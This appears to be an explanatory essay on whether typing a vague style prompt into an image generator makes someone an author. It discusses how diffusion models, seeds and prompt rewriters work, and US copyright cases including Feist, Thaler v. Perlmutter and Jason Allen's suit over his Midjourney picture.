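# Asking a generative AI for a vague style: whether it is creative authorship, and how it differs from directed creative work

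## What a prompt does, and what it means to be an author

Generative systems are programs that produce images, text, music or video from an instruction, using patterns learned from existing works. The instruction is called the prompt, and the result is the output. According to OpenAI's product announcement *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with that company's tools alone. Some prompts run to several paragraphs, while others name a mood, a genre or a style and leave nearly everything else open. Someone who types one of these vague style prompts and posts the result as "my poster" is claiming to be its author, and people disagree sharply about whether that claim is true.

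Three imaginary people illustrate the disagreement. Ana types "dreamy retro travel poster" into an image generator and keeps the first result. Ben runs similar prompts 200 times, gets four images each time, and keeps one of the 800 he looks at. Cara supplies her own sketch, fixes the layout, redraws the lettering and repaints parts of the picture.

Ben is re-rolling. Every run starts afresh, so nothing he liked in the 150th batch carries over into the 151st unless he describes it in the prompt. Cara is steering, because each change she makes stays in the next version and she builds on it. Her sketch is also an expressive input, something she made that a viewer can still see in the finished poster. All three may end up with equally attractive posters.

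### From four words to a picture

In most image generators, a text encoder, itself a language model, converts the prompt into lists of numbers, one list for each word or fragment of a word. A second network uses those numbers to turn random noise into a picture, removing some of the noise at each of a series of steps. A colour image 512 pixels square contains 786,432 values, which is a lot to process at every step. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, the dominant approach therefore works on a compressed version of the image, typically an eighth of the size along each side, and a decoder expands the result at the end.

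Each step obeys a short rule. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, give it for flow matching, the method behind many recent generators. In slightly simplified notation:

x′ = x + (s′ − s) · v(x, s, c)

Here x is the current picture, s is the current noise level (1 for pure noise, 0 for a clean image), s′ is the next, lower level, and c is the encoded prompt. The function v is the trained network's estimate of the direction from a clean picture towards noise. Since s′ is smaller than s, each step moves the opposite way, towards a clean picture. To train v, engineers mix known amounts of noise into existing pictures and adjust the network until it predicts the difference between the noise and the picture.

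Ana's words enter the rule only as c. The first x is noise, and everything the system has learned about posters, skies and lettering is in v, which the developer fixed before Ana wrote her prompt. Her four words narrow the range of pictures that can come out, but they do not pick one.

The seed, a number from which the software computes the starting noise, does that. *Seeds*, a help page for the image generator Midjourney, explains that users can set any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and that the system picks one at random if they don't. A single prompt on one version of Midjourney therefore has more than four billion possible starting points. Adobe's Firefly also begins each image with a random number, according to *Understanding Firefly API Seeds*. If Ana had clicked again, she would have received a different poster and might have kept that one instead.

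A user who locks the seed and repeats the prompt gets a nearly identical picture, though the U.S. Copyright Office notes in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that even this does not always guarantee perfect consistency. Midjourney recommends locking seeds for testing, but warns that they can't carry a style or a character from one prompt to another and that they have the least impact on the final image. That warning is mostly about what happens when the prompt or the settings change. When those stay the same, the seed is the main thing left to vary. Xu, Zhang and Shi likewise note in *Secret Seeds in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that one fixed prompt gives many images as the seed changes.

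Noise makes two results differ, but much of what they have in common comes from defaults, the choices the system supplies where the prompt gives no instruction. Some defaults are ordinary settings. Midjourney's *Stylize* page describes a slider from 0 to 1000 that controls how freely the system embellishes a request. The slider is set to 100 unless the user moves it, and at high values the image can stray from the details of the prompt. Midjourney stated in an older version of the page that it had trained the system to favour artistic colour, composition and forms, so even a person who has never heard of the slider gets images shaped partly by the company's taste.

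Other defaults come with the words themselves. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Roadmap to Quantum Aesthetics*, gave Midjourney the single word "quantum". With Midjourney's built-in look switched on, the pictures often contained faces, silhouettes or geometrical shapes. In raw mode, which suppresses the preference for cinematic lighting and colour grading, the system produced flowing abstract forms in fluorescent colours, somewhat like galaxies. Quantum mechanics has no visual appearance, and Liu and Chen read the images as the visual associations that the word has gathered across the training material. "Retro" presumably works the same way, bringing in whatever a very large number of pictures with that sort of label share.

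In extreme cases, the prompt contributes almost nothing. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) examines how Midjourney responds to words it has no strong associations for. Because text-to-image models always return a picture, Midjourney falls back on a small stock of images that recur across unrelated prompts. The study found such images in a collection of more than 750,000. One of them, a painting of a woman with a cloud across her face, can appear in response to *pagpag*, the Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers. Ana is unlikely to get one of these images, because familiar words pull the result towards familiar imagery, and "retro" and "travel poster" are very familiar. But the mechanism is the same in both cases, since the system produces a complete, polished picture however little the person has specified.

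A text generator instead computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens so far, draws one, and repeats. Chance enters at every token, whereas in an image generator it enters mainly through the starting noise. The same technique can produce pictures and sound. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a single model of this kind that handles text, audio and images, and an analysis by the German technology site heise online, *Image generator from GPT-4o*, contrasts it with Midjourney and with OpenAI's earlier DALL-E. Hybrid systems plan a picture token by token and then render it by removing noise. Music generators also use both methods. The user's situation is much the same in every medium, since "something dreamy" leaves at least as much open in a song as in a poster.

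### When the software rewrites the prompt

The encoder often receives words that the user didn't type, because many commercial systems first have a language model expand the prompt. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* gives an example in which an 18-word prompt asks for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, as an oil painting in the style of Van Gogh. The rewriter returns two versions, one for each of two images, and each is more than 120 words long. One adds a finely tailored tuxedo, a jaunty angle for the hat, and a background of blue, yellow and green. The other adds a black jacket, a proud posture, and sharp shadows that bring out the texture of the fur. Google switches the rewriter on by default for several versions of its Imagen generator, though users can turn it off.

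In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, the user asks for a grey tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the original left ambiguous. It also makes both animals cute and friendly and adds "a warm, heartwarming style", though the user specified no mood. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, customers who used DALL-E 3 could not turn the rewriting off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that goes further, using live web searches and a reasoning stage to turn "a basic prompt" into a finished image.

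Developers do this because it works. Abdulrahman and colleagues tested a rewriter on prompts whose content the system has to infer, such as "a cherry tree in winter", which the generator alone painted in spring blossom. Rewriting raised the share of requirements that the images met from 37.7% to 50.8%. On prompts that only needed more detail, the share rose less, from 69.3% to 72.1%. Rewriting also made each image take 1.64 times as long. The team therefore trained the text encoder to reproduce the effect of rewriting, so that it supplies details such as the cherry tree's bare branches and snow with almost no added time.

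A rewriter makes it harder to trace a picture back to a person. A long, specific prompt is normally good evidence that somebody had something specific in mind, but here a language model may have written the details. If the user can read the expanded prompt, she can cut what she dislikes and add things of her own, and she is then making decisions that Ana never made. If the expansion happens inside the encoder, she has no expanded prompt to read.

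### Ideas, expression and the names of styles

Copyright can protect expression, which is the particular form someone gives an idea, but anyone may use the general idea behind it. The US copyright statute excludes ideas from protection, and the Supreme Court restated the rule in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). For example, making a seaside town on a travel poster look like a half-remembered holiday from the 1930s is an idea, while the steamer at the lower left, the exact pink of the sky and the curve of the promenade are expression.

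The difference is one of degree, and no formula determines when a description is specific enough. A long prompt can also be a piece of expressive writing itself, but that does not settle who is the author of the picture.

A style name refers to features that many works share. For a retro travel poster these might be flat colour, simplified shapes and heavy lettering. Copyright does not protect styles, so Ana needs nobody's permission to ask for one, and asking gives her no claim over it. Style names are vague, but a single word can change the whole surface of a picture, as "quantum" did for Liu and Chen, even though the person who typed it has decided very little. A historian of posters may know a great deal about the retro style and have particular lithographs in mind, but if she types Ana's four words, the generator receives the same input.

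### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about AI and authorship often go wrong because one person is talking about art and another about law, or about who may sell the picture.

Artistic authorship, which no office registers, concerns whose work the poster is, meaning who deserves the credit if it is good and who should answer for it if it is not. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) distinguishes the judgement that a work is creative from the judgement that a particular person created it. The two used to go together, more or less. Generative systems separate them, because Ana's poster can be new and lovely without anyone being able to tell from that what Ana did.

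Copyright law defines legal authorship, and the rules vary by country. The U.S. Supreme Court has described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The creative threshold is low, and a careless holiday snapshot will usually pass it. The legal meaning of "author" can also differ completely from the ordinary one, since under American employment rules a studio can be the legal author of a film its staff drew. The U.S. Copyright Office has concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them the authors of AI outputs, though this position has critics.

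A provider's terms may give the user whatever rights the company has in the output. This contract prevents the company from later claiming Ana's poster, but it cannot create a copyright that the law does not recognise. So Ana might own the poster under the terms and still have no legal power to stop a stranger from printing it on mugs.

Whether prompting takes skill is a separate question, and fairly clearly it can. Simonen and colleagues describe the usual practice as a loop in which people write a prompt, look at the result and adjust the wording until they are satisfied. Liu and Chen gave "quantum" and the name of an object different numerical weights, then tried a range of ratios. Judging by eye, they found the best blend at 0.5 for a lamp and 2.2 for a restaurant, which a beginner would not guess. Ben, after 200 runs, has probably picked up some of this skill too.

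Skill and effort do not settle the other questions. In *Feist* the Supreme Court rejected the theory that hard work alone earns a copyright. A picture researcher who finds the right photograph among 800 in an archive has shown skill, but nobody credits the researcher as the photographer. Ben can fairly reply that, unlike the archive's photographs, his 800 posters did not exist before he went looking.

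## The case that a vague request is not authorship

Ben's reply is a fair one, and his posters really are new. The people who deny that he and Ana are authors can accept that, and they can accept that the posters are beautiful too. What they care about is who settled how the posters look. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The author of a picture is whoever settles its particular features, such as where the steamer sits and which pink the sky is. Having the general idea for the picture isn't enough.
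2. A vague style prompt conveys only a general idea.
3. The generative system fills in the particular features.
4. So the person who typed the prompt is not the picture's author.

The argument concludes only that the person making a vague request is not the author. It doesn't follow that the system is, because a picture may have no author at all, just as frost on a window has none. In Ana's case, the second and third premises look secure because her four words settle so little. The argument is harder to defend for longer prompts, and some people think its first premise is too strict.

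### The bespectacled cat

The U.S. Copyright Office has made the argument most fully. In August 2023 it asked the public about AI and copyright and received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether copyright can cover AI outputs. Most commenters agreed that typing a simple prompt doesn't make anyone the author of the result. The Office agreed in its January 2025 report, and went further than many of them by concluding the same about detailed prompts.

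The Copyright Office gave two reasons why prompts alone don't make a user the author. First, prompts work as instructions, and instructions convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Second, users don't control how the system carries out the instructions. The Office needs the second reason for long prompts, which it concedes might contain the user's own expression. It took its standard for control from disputes over commissioned work, in which a person who has someone else carry out a plan remains the author only if the other person's work is "rote or mechanical transcription". A typist taking dictation meets that standard, but in the Office's view an image generator doesn't, and one that rewrites the prompt internally is even further from meeting it.

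To illustrate, the Office typed a 46-word prompt into Google's Gemini, requesting a professional photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in foggy, stormy weather. The prompt also included a string of photographic terms such as "medium shot" and "volumetric fog". The resulting picture had the cat, the spectacles and the pipe, but lacked the "highly detailed wood" that the Office had also requested. The Office had not specified the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, or what it wore under the robe, so Gemini supplied all of these, and it added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

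This experiment is thin because the Office ran only one prompt, which it chose itself, on one system. Better models also make failures like the missing wood less common. A year later, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) set aside newer models that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. The brief opposes Jason Allen, who is suing over the Office's refusal to register a picture he made with at least 624 prompts. But even a perfect model that followed every word of the prompt would have to invent details the prompt left out, such as the cat's breed. The system invented nearly all the features of Ana's poster because her four vague words specified so little.

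The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that its conclusion could change if future systems give users enough control. It adds that better automatic rewriting of prompts would strengthen that conclusion.

The Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade group, objected that prompts do more than slightly influence a system's output, since someone who asks Midjourney for a city under water will get one. That is true, and the Copyright Office can agree, because a city under water is an idea and thousands of different pictures would satisfy the request.

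Universal Music Group's general counsel made the same point about songs in a letter that the U.S. Copyright Office quotes (Harleston, 2024). The letter compares a user who claims a generated song to a person who asks a musical friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then pretends to be its co-owner. Universal isn't neutral, since it is suing companies that make music generators, but the comparison is hard to dismiss. The friend has to find the tune, the words and the chords, and the request doesn't help with any of them. Unlike the AI, the friend is a person with a claim to the song. Nobody competes with Ana for her poster, but that doesn't strengthen her own claim to it.

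### Re-rolling and hard work

Copyright rewards original authorship, so the time and money Ben spent on his poster don't count towards his claim, even if they make it look better than Ana's. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feist* that hard work alone does not earn copyright. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had compiled its subscribers' names, towns and numbers in a telephone book, and Feist, a publisher of larger directories, copied many of the listings without permission. Some lower courts had protected that kind of labour under a "sweat of the brow" theory. The Supreme Court found nothing to protect in the listings, because Rural had not created the facts and alphabetical order was the obvious way to arrange them. The U.S. Copyright Office applies this reasoning to repeated prompting.

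Persistence might still matter if it gave Ben more control, but the U.S. Copyright Office says it doesn't. A revised prompt goes through the same process as the first one, so the user is "re-rolling" the dice and gets more outputs to choose from without gaining control over any of them. In its brief against Allen, the Office points out that nothing in the record suggests his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th.

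This argument is a little hasty, because Ben looks at each batch before he writes the next prompt. The early batches can therefore influence the later ones through him, even if the software keeps no trace of them. How much that helps depends on what he learns from them. If he learns to describe the steamer, the promenade and the lettering, he is no longer writing vague prompts, and the argument against Ana applies less well to him. If he keeps typing variations of "dreamy retro travel poster", he gets more pictures, but his idea stays much the same.

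The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association more generously compared prompting to a painter dabbing at a canvas until it matches the vision, while the Authors Guild compared it to a roulette wheel with infinite possibilities. The painter seems to fit Ben less well, because each dab stays on the canvas and the painter responds to it with the next.

Other commenters brought up Jackson Pollock, who did not control exactly where his paint landed. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of the texture and the placement of each addition, and used his own body to carry out those choices. The Office objects to a lack of control rather than to chance itself, so an artist can leave much to accident and remain the author, provided the artist decides enough of the rest.

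Daniel Gervais, a law professor, compares the prompter to someone who walks into a gallery of African savanna pictures looking for an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance. The visitor may well find one, but finding it doesn't make them its author. Ben's complaint about the photo archive applies here too, because the paintings existed before the visitor arrived. But if the gallery's staff painted forty new elephants while the visitor waited, the visitor would have caused the pictures to exist and still not have painted an elephant. This leaves open whether picking one picture out of 800 can itself be a creative act, since editors and curators get credit for choosing.

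### Ted Chiang on choices

These arguments are mostly about copyright, but in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about art. He proposes that art results from making a lot of choices. A writer chooses almost every word of a story, so a ten-thousand-word story takes, to oversimplify, ten thousand choices. A hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred, and by the same count Ana made four. If a system turns the hundred-word prompt into a ten-thousand-word story, Chiang thinks it fills in the other 9,900 or so choices with an average of what other writers have chosen, or by imitating one particular writer.

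Chiang counts choices to introduce his main claim, that an artist can't separate the large choices from the small ones. He describes people who tell novelists they have a great idea for a novel and offer to share it for half the proceeds. They regard the sentences as a nuisance, though much of the novel is made in writing them. He doubts that even a thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced each sentence with another of the same meaning. In a poster, the small choices include the spacing of the letters and the weight of a shadow. Ana, like the people Chiang describes, has supplied only an idea, and hers is less detailed than theirs.

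Chiang discusses Bennett Miller, a film director who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to arrive at the 20 in an exhibition, writing detailed prompts and repeatedly telling the system to revise the results. Chiang allows that someone who had such fine control through text could deserve to be called an artist. In a later interview, Erickson's *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), he compares image-making tools to vehicle controls. A pilot's yoke has to move in more ways than a steering wheel because a plane can move in more ways than a car. Pictures can vary in an enormous number of ways, and Photoshop gives its user a great many separate controls to match, while a short prompt gives very few.

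The Common Reader, a literary blog, objects that Chiang overlooks how different a system's choices can be when someone prompts it repeatedly. That is a good point in favor of Miller, whose case Chiang had already accepted, and perhaps of Ben, but it doesn't help someone who prompts once. A more serious problem is that choices aren't equal. A poet may spend a week on one word and a novelist may write a page out of habit, so counting words will sometimes give silly answers. Still, no sensible way of weighting choices would close a gap as large as the one between Ana's prompt and a finished poster.

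Chiang also argues that averaging makes AI writing bland. This is the least secure part of the essay, because it is a prediction about quality and the models keep improving. His point about credit doesn't depend on it. He grants that the prompt "A knight in a suit of armor fights a fire-breathing dragon" might produce an exquisitely rendered picture, but says that the person who typed it can't claim credit for that.

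In the interview, Chiang also makes the harsher charge of plagiarism. He imagines a kiosk where people type in an idea for a book, and a librarian finds the closest match in a vast library, changes the proper nouns and hands over the text. Chiang says the customer is not the author, and is a plagiarist even if the books are out of copyright and the customer has no idea how the kiosk works. He seems right about authorship. The plagiarism charge is doubtful when applied to Ana, because a plagiarist passes off somebody else's work as their own, and an image generator does not normally hand over one artist's poster with the names changed. Chiang admits that the generators' results may be further from the originals than the kiosk's, but doesn't think this changes the ethics. Someone could reasonably think the difference matters ethically and still agree that Ana is not the author.

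### Why naming a style is weaker than describing a scene

Chiang's prompt specifies more than Ana's. It names two characters, a knight and a dragon, and says what they are doing, so a viewer can check the picture for them. Ana's words, "dreamy" and "retro," describe only a style, which a picture of almost anything could have.

The U.S. Copyright Office makes a legal version of this point against Allen. Allen argued that he had expressed his own idea by using terms for his picture's tone and for its style or era. The Office answered that he was confusing the idea of a style, such as Renaissance art, with the expression of that style. It gives the example of asking for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user will probably get something that mentions copyright and sounds Shakespearean, but the technology will decide the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

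Mood words also fail to control the output in one of the Office's examples. Someone asked Midjourney for a "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy". Of the four rabbits it produced, several had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked clearly unhappy. A current model would presumably get the ears right, because "low ears" is a definite instruction. "Happy" is less definite, because a system can satisfy it with a smile, a leap or a bright sky, and the user hasn't chosen among them.

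The philosopher Richard Wollheim, who wrote about painting before generative AI, drew a distinction that helps to explain why naming a style adds so little to a claim of authorship. Many artists share a general style, such as Impressionism or Art Deco, and its name mostly serves to sort pictures. Wollheim thought that an individual style, which belongs to one artist, was psychologically real. It consists of ways of working that the artist has formed over time, and it helps to explain why that artist's pictures look as they do.

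A vague style prompt names a general style, often an imprecise one ("retro" covers several decades). Ana's own manner of drawing or arranging things, if she has one, has no effect on the poster. As with "quantum", whatever the style word changes comes from the system's training. Naming an individual artist wouldn't help, because if she asked for Van Gogh's manner she would get an approximation of his style, not her own. An illustrator who feeds in her own drawings has a stronger claim to authorship, because the individual style that survives in the output may be hers.

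It seems possible for people to develop an individual style of prompting, with a recognisable taste that runs through hundreds of pictures. That would be evidence of something like authorship over the whole series, but a single four-word request is too short to show such a taste.

### What *Thaler v. Perlmutter* decided

American courts have not accepted the case against treating prompters as authors, although a well-known decision about an AI-generated picture may suggest otherwise. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by a generative system he had built and called the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the work autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal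 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Writing for three judges, Millett (2025) held that the Copyright Act requires a human being to have authored the work in the first instance.

The Act doesn't define "author", so Millett looked at its other provisions. Under these, authors own property, sign documents, have nationalities, and may leave widows and children. Their copyrights usually last for their lifetimes plus 70 years. Joint authors have to intend to combine their work, and Millett wrote that machines do not intend anything. She didn't make each of these a condition, since married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights. But the provisions as a whole make sense only if authors are human. The Office had also required a human author since at least 1973, and Millett inferred that Congress accepted this when it passed the Act in 1976.

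This reasoning rules out the Creativity Machine as an author, but it doesn't cover Ana's case. Thaler argued in court that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. But he had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously, the trial court found that he had given up the argument, and the appeals court did not rule on it. Millett also set aside the question of how much AI can contribute before a person's claim fails, since Thaler had listed the machine as the sole author. She left open whether the Constitution also requires a human author.

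One passage in Millett's opinion is better read as limiting who can be an author than as promising that every user is one. It requires the author to be human, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", and not the machine. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the publisher's legal blog, concludes that the rule will have little practical effect, since it comes down to naming the person as author. But naming a person may not be enough, because the Copyright Office has refused to register AI-generated images even when the application named a human author.

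On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The petition concerned works made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", according to Artificial Inventor's *Thaler v Perlmutter*. Declining the case did not decide that question, and most people who type prompts would say that they did contribute something. The reasoning about the cat is therefore a federal agency's considered view, and a court could still reject it, as Allen's lawsuit asks.

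### Snapshots, haiku and long prompts

Copyright covers most careless snapshots, so one might expect it to cover the product of four chosen words. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court called the required level of creativity "extremely low" and said that even a slight amount would be enough. Ana's choice of "dreamy" over "gritty" might seem to meet that standard.

The low threshold for creativity applies to what a person has contributed to the expression, so there must be a contribution before anyone can ask whether it is creative enough. A person taking a photograph makes one almost by accident, because standing in one spot and pressing the button at one moment fixes the angle, framing and instant of that exact picture. The U.S. Copyright Office maintains, in its reply to Allen, whose picture had won a state art competition, that it never found the picture insufficiently creative. It refused to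 register the whole because Allen had not authored the AI-generated part and would not disclaim it.

Ana's defender can reply that her choice of "dreamy" affected the expression, because the poster would have looked different if she had asked for "gritty." This is true, but the man who wanted a pretty love song also affected the song, which would have been different if he had asked for a sad one. Here the two sides disagree about the first premise. If causing a work to have some general character is enough for authorship, then Ana is an author, and so is anyone who orders a work by describing its general character. Most people who think about the song will want a stricter test.

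If art comes from making a lot of choices, as Chiang argues, then a haiku, with only 17 syllables, would seem to be barely art. It makes more sense to look at the share of the finished work that the person chose than at the total number of choices, since a poet chooses every word of a haiku. Chiang's own complaint in Erickson's interview, that generative AI is "all about small inputs and big outputs", is about this ratio. Ana could publish the words "dreamy retro travel poster" as a very short poem and be the author of all of it, but she would have difficulty claiming authorship of the picture.

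Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a factory-made urinal he submitted to an exhibition in 1917, seems to be a counterexample to the claim that art always needs many choices. Many critics regard it as one of the most important artworks of the twentieth century, though Duchamp settled almost nothing about its shape. But nobody credits him with designing the urinal. His work was choosing it, naming it and submitting it. Ana could similarly present the fact that four words now produce a finished poster as conceptual art. A vague prompt would suit that work, but she would be making a different claim from "I made this poster".

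The most substantial challenge comes from Sookman, a Canadian copyright lawyer, who thinks the Office's conclusion about prompts is too broad. He agrees that copyright doesn't protect mere ideas, but points out that American courts protect original combinations of ideas, and find infringement where someone copies a story's plot, setting, pace and sequence without copying any of its sentences. If taking a story's structure can be copying, then inventing the structure must be a form of authorship. So if someone writes a detailed plot in a prompt and the system's story follows it, they should have a copyright in the plot as it appears in the story, even if the system wrote every sentence.

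This seems right, and it shows that the Office generalized too quickly from its cat example. The Office already accepts that a person can remain the author of her own drawing when it is still perceptible in the output. It is hard to see why a detailed plot that is also perceptible there should be treated differently just because she typed it into the prompt box. Sookman also points out that copyright needn't extend to every part of a work, so it shouldn't matter that Gemini left out the wood and added a hand. He concedes that the protection would be thin, covering only the original elements that came from the prompt.

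Because of that concession, his argument doesn't help Ana. "Dreamy", "retro" and "travel poster" are all stock ideas, and combining them is not original. If we remove everything in her poster that didn't come from her prompt, nothing is left for even a thin copyright to cover. Someone who has worked out a whole scene and written it down has a much stronger claim, and the Office's two reasons should not have led to the same answer for both of them.

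Ben falls somewhere between them. Sookman argues that unpredictable outputs don't show that a person lacks control over the end result, because repeatedly rejecting the wrong ones may itself be a way of exercising skill and judgement. This is the argument that matters most for Ben, who rejected 799 posters.

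## The case that asking and choosing can be authorship

The closest real-life counterpart to Ben is Jason Allen, a Colorado man who is suing the Copyright Office. Allen entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney, which produced four images each time. He chose the one that became *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a scene of women in Victorian-style dresses inside a vast opera house, from about 2,500 pictures. It won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, which outraged artists around the world, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*. Allen's lawsuit, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, is the main American test of whether asking and choosing can add up to authorship.

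### Allen's 624 prompts

In *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) says he began by picturing women in Victorian dresses and space helmets singing opera on a stage. After each batch of images, he worked out which instructions Midjourney had followed, then reworded some, cut others and added new ones. He says the work took more than 114 hours. He compares himself to a film director whose cameraman keeps missing the shot, and points out that the record for takes of a scene with dialogue is only 148.

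When he had a batch he liked, he picked one image and used Midjourney's variations feature to produce four new images with a similar style and composition. He chose one of those, enlarged it, fixed flaws in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another AI program. The U.S. Copyright Office says in its 2026 brief that the subjects, poses, composition and lighting hardly changed between the Midjourney image and the finished work.

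Allen applied for registration in September 2022, named himself as the only author and did not mention AI. The examiner learned about Midjourney from the press coverage and asked for the prompts. Allen refused and instead listed the kinds of thing they covered, such as the overall subject, type of scene, tone, use of colour, composition, style or era, and how lifelike the image should be. The Office has never seen the prompts themselves.

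Allen's complaint gives several reasons for not revealing his prompts. An examiner might reject the picture because of the number or complexity of the prompts, or might treat them as mere ideas. He also argues that revealing them would be like explaining a magic trick, because "once it becomes known, it seems far less impressive", and that nobody asks painters for a video of themselves painting. The comparison with painters is partly fair, but paint on a canvas is already decent evidence that somebody put it there. With a generated picture, the prompts are the best evidence of what the person decided, and Allen's case depends on his having decided a lot.

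The Office accepted that Allen had added some authorship in Photoshop, and it offered to register that part if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. Allen declined, and the Office refused registration three times between December 2022 and September 2023. His decision is understandable. He complains that an Australian artist put the whole picture into his own work and that someone was selling copies on Etsy, and a copyright in the retouching would probably not have stopped either of them.

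Allen's complaint contains a better argument than the one about hours. He says that if Midjourney had learned from different pictures and given him different results, he would have kept revising until he got the image he wanted. If that is true, his idea of the picture explains the result better than the luck of the starting noise does. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in the same way, by adjusting the heat until the room is warm enough, whatever the weather. Allen could even have controlled features he never mentioned in a prompt, by rejecting every picture that lacked them.

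But rejecting pictures gave Allen control only over the features he would have insisted on. If he would have been just as happy with one more singer, or with a blue dress instead of a red one, then the system settled those things, however many batches he went through. The Office points out that Allen never claimed to have specified the number of people, the colours of particular dresses, the content of the background or the placement of the lights. It considers only his prompts, so it overlooks what he may have controlled through rejection. Still, 2,500 pictures are enough for someone to insist on only a handful of features. The complaint also describes the picture he imagined in two ways. In one paragraph women in space helmets perform for an audience, and in another women with orbs for heads stare through a portal. These may be the same image, but it is hard to tell how definite it was.

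The Office also treats Allen's 624 attempts as evidence against him, since he had to keep trying until Midjourney happened to produce something acceptable. But novelists write many drafts, and nobody concludes that they can't control their sentences. The number of attempts matters less than how much each one keeps from the last, and a novelist's second draft usually keeps most of the first. The Office says Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. That isn't quite true of the last stage, when the variations kept the general composition of a picture he had chosen. This was a step towards steering the result, although Midjourney had generated that composition.

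In August 2025 Allen asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* reports his argument that the Office is trying to "police a creator's methods", and that unforeseen results are a normal part of making art. In January 2026 the Office asked the judge to rule in its favour instead. It pointed to Allen's statement that he had "refined this idea over 600 times", noting that copyright doesn't protect ideas. It also cited a Midjourney example in which the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers with different shapes, eyes and shades of green. That example fits Ana's situation well, but a three-word prompt is weak evidence about one that took 624 attempts.

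The case was still undecided on July 7, 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Another law firm, McBrayer, had expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. The ruling may not settle the general question. The Office wants the judge to decide only whether its refusal was reasonable, while Allen wants him to consider the law afresh. The judge could also uphold the refusal on the narrow ground that Allen did not author *all* of the picture, without deciding whether Allen authored part of it. The Office maintains that, even if Allen wins, he can get at most a new decision on his application.

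### Adopting an accident

Allen does not say he planned everything in the picture, so he needs a reason why he can claim the parts he didn't plan. He takes one from *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 federal appeals court decision about mezzotints, a kind of engraving, that reproduced old paintings anyone was free to copy. Catalda argued that the mezzotints were only copies and so had no copyright. The court disagreed, because the engravers had not tried to imitate the paintings exactly and their versions were different enough to count as new.

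The court added that the differences would have counted even if they had been accidental. A copyist with bad eyesight, or one startled by a clap of thunder, might make a variation he never intended, and he "may adopt it as his and copyright it". Lawyers call this idea authorship by adoption, the view that a person can become the author of something unplanned by deciding to accept it. Some people who wrote to the Office in 2023 built on it.

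Adoption would support Ana's claim to authorship at least as much as Allen's. The engraver in the example has one accident, likes it and leaves it in, rather than comparing hundreds and keeping the best. Ana treated her first poster in much the same way.

The Office replies that the thunderclap passage was a side remark that did not decide the case. It adds that the passage concerned the engraver's own expression, which can be his whether or not he meant it, and that nobody becomes the author of someone else's expression by approving it. But this doesn't explain what makes the slip the engraver's, since he did not intend it and may not have noticed it until later. If it is his because he caused it, Ana caused her poster too. If it is his because his hand made the mark, it becomes hard to explain how photographers can own their pictures.

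A better answer is that the engraver's slip became part of work he was already doing. He had decided nearly every other line on the plate. Ana adopts the whole poster, so there is no work of hers for the accident to be part of. Allen is somewhere in between, and how close he is to the engraver depends on how much of the image his undisclosed prompts determined.

The law professors Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo have a different objection, which the U.S. Copyright Office quotes in its 2025 report. If accepting a finished result could replace taking part in making it, they argue, copyright would name the wrong author and would in effect give people rights in ideas, because anyone with an idea could claim something that happened to match it. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* likens adoption to claiming copyright in a work one has found. Allen partly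 concedes this, accepting that picking up one shell on a beach may not make it yours.

Ben would say that he asked for his poster, whereas nobody asked for the shell. That is a real difference, but accepting the result adds very little, so his claim to authorship rests mainly on the request and depends greatly on what he asked for.

### Paint and wild animals

The comparison with Jackson Pollock came partly from Tim Boucher, an artist who had written to the Office about it. He took the Office's reply about how much Pollock controlled as a challenge, and wrote that he could think of half a dozen interesting ways round every item on its list. He is probably right, since someone could fix a palette, decide where each new element goes, and use each result as the starting point for the next. But a person who did all that would be working much more like Cara than like Ben.

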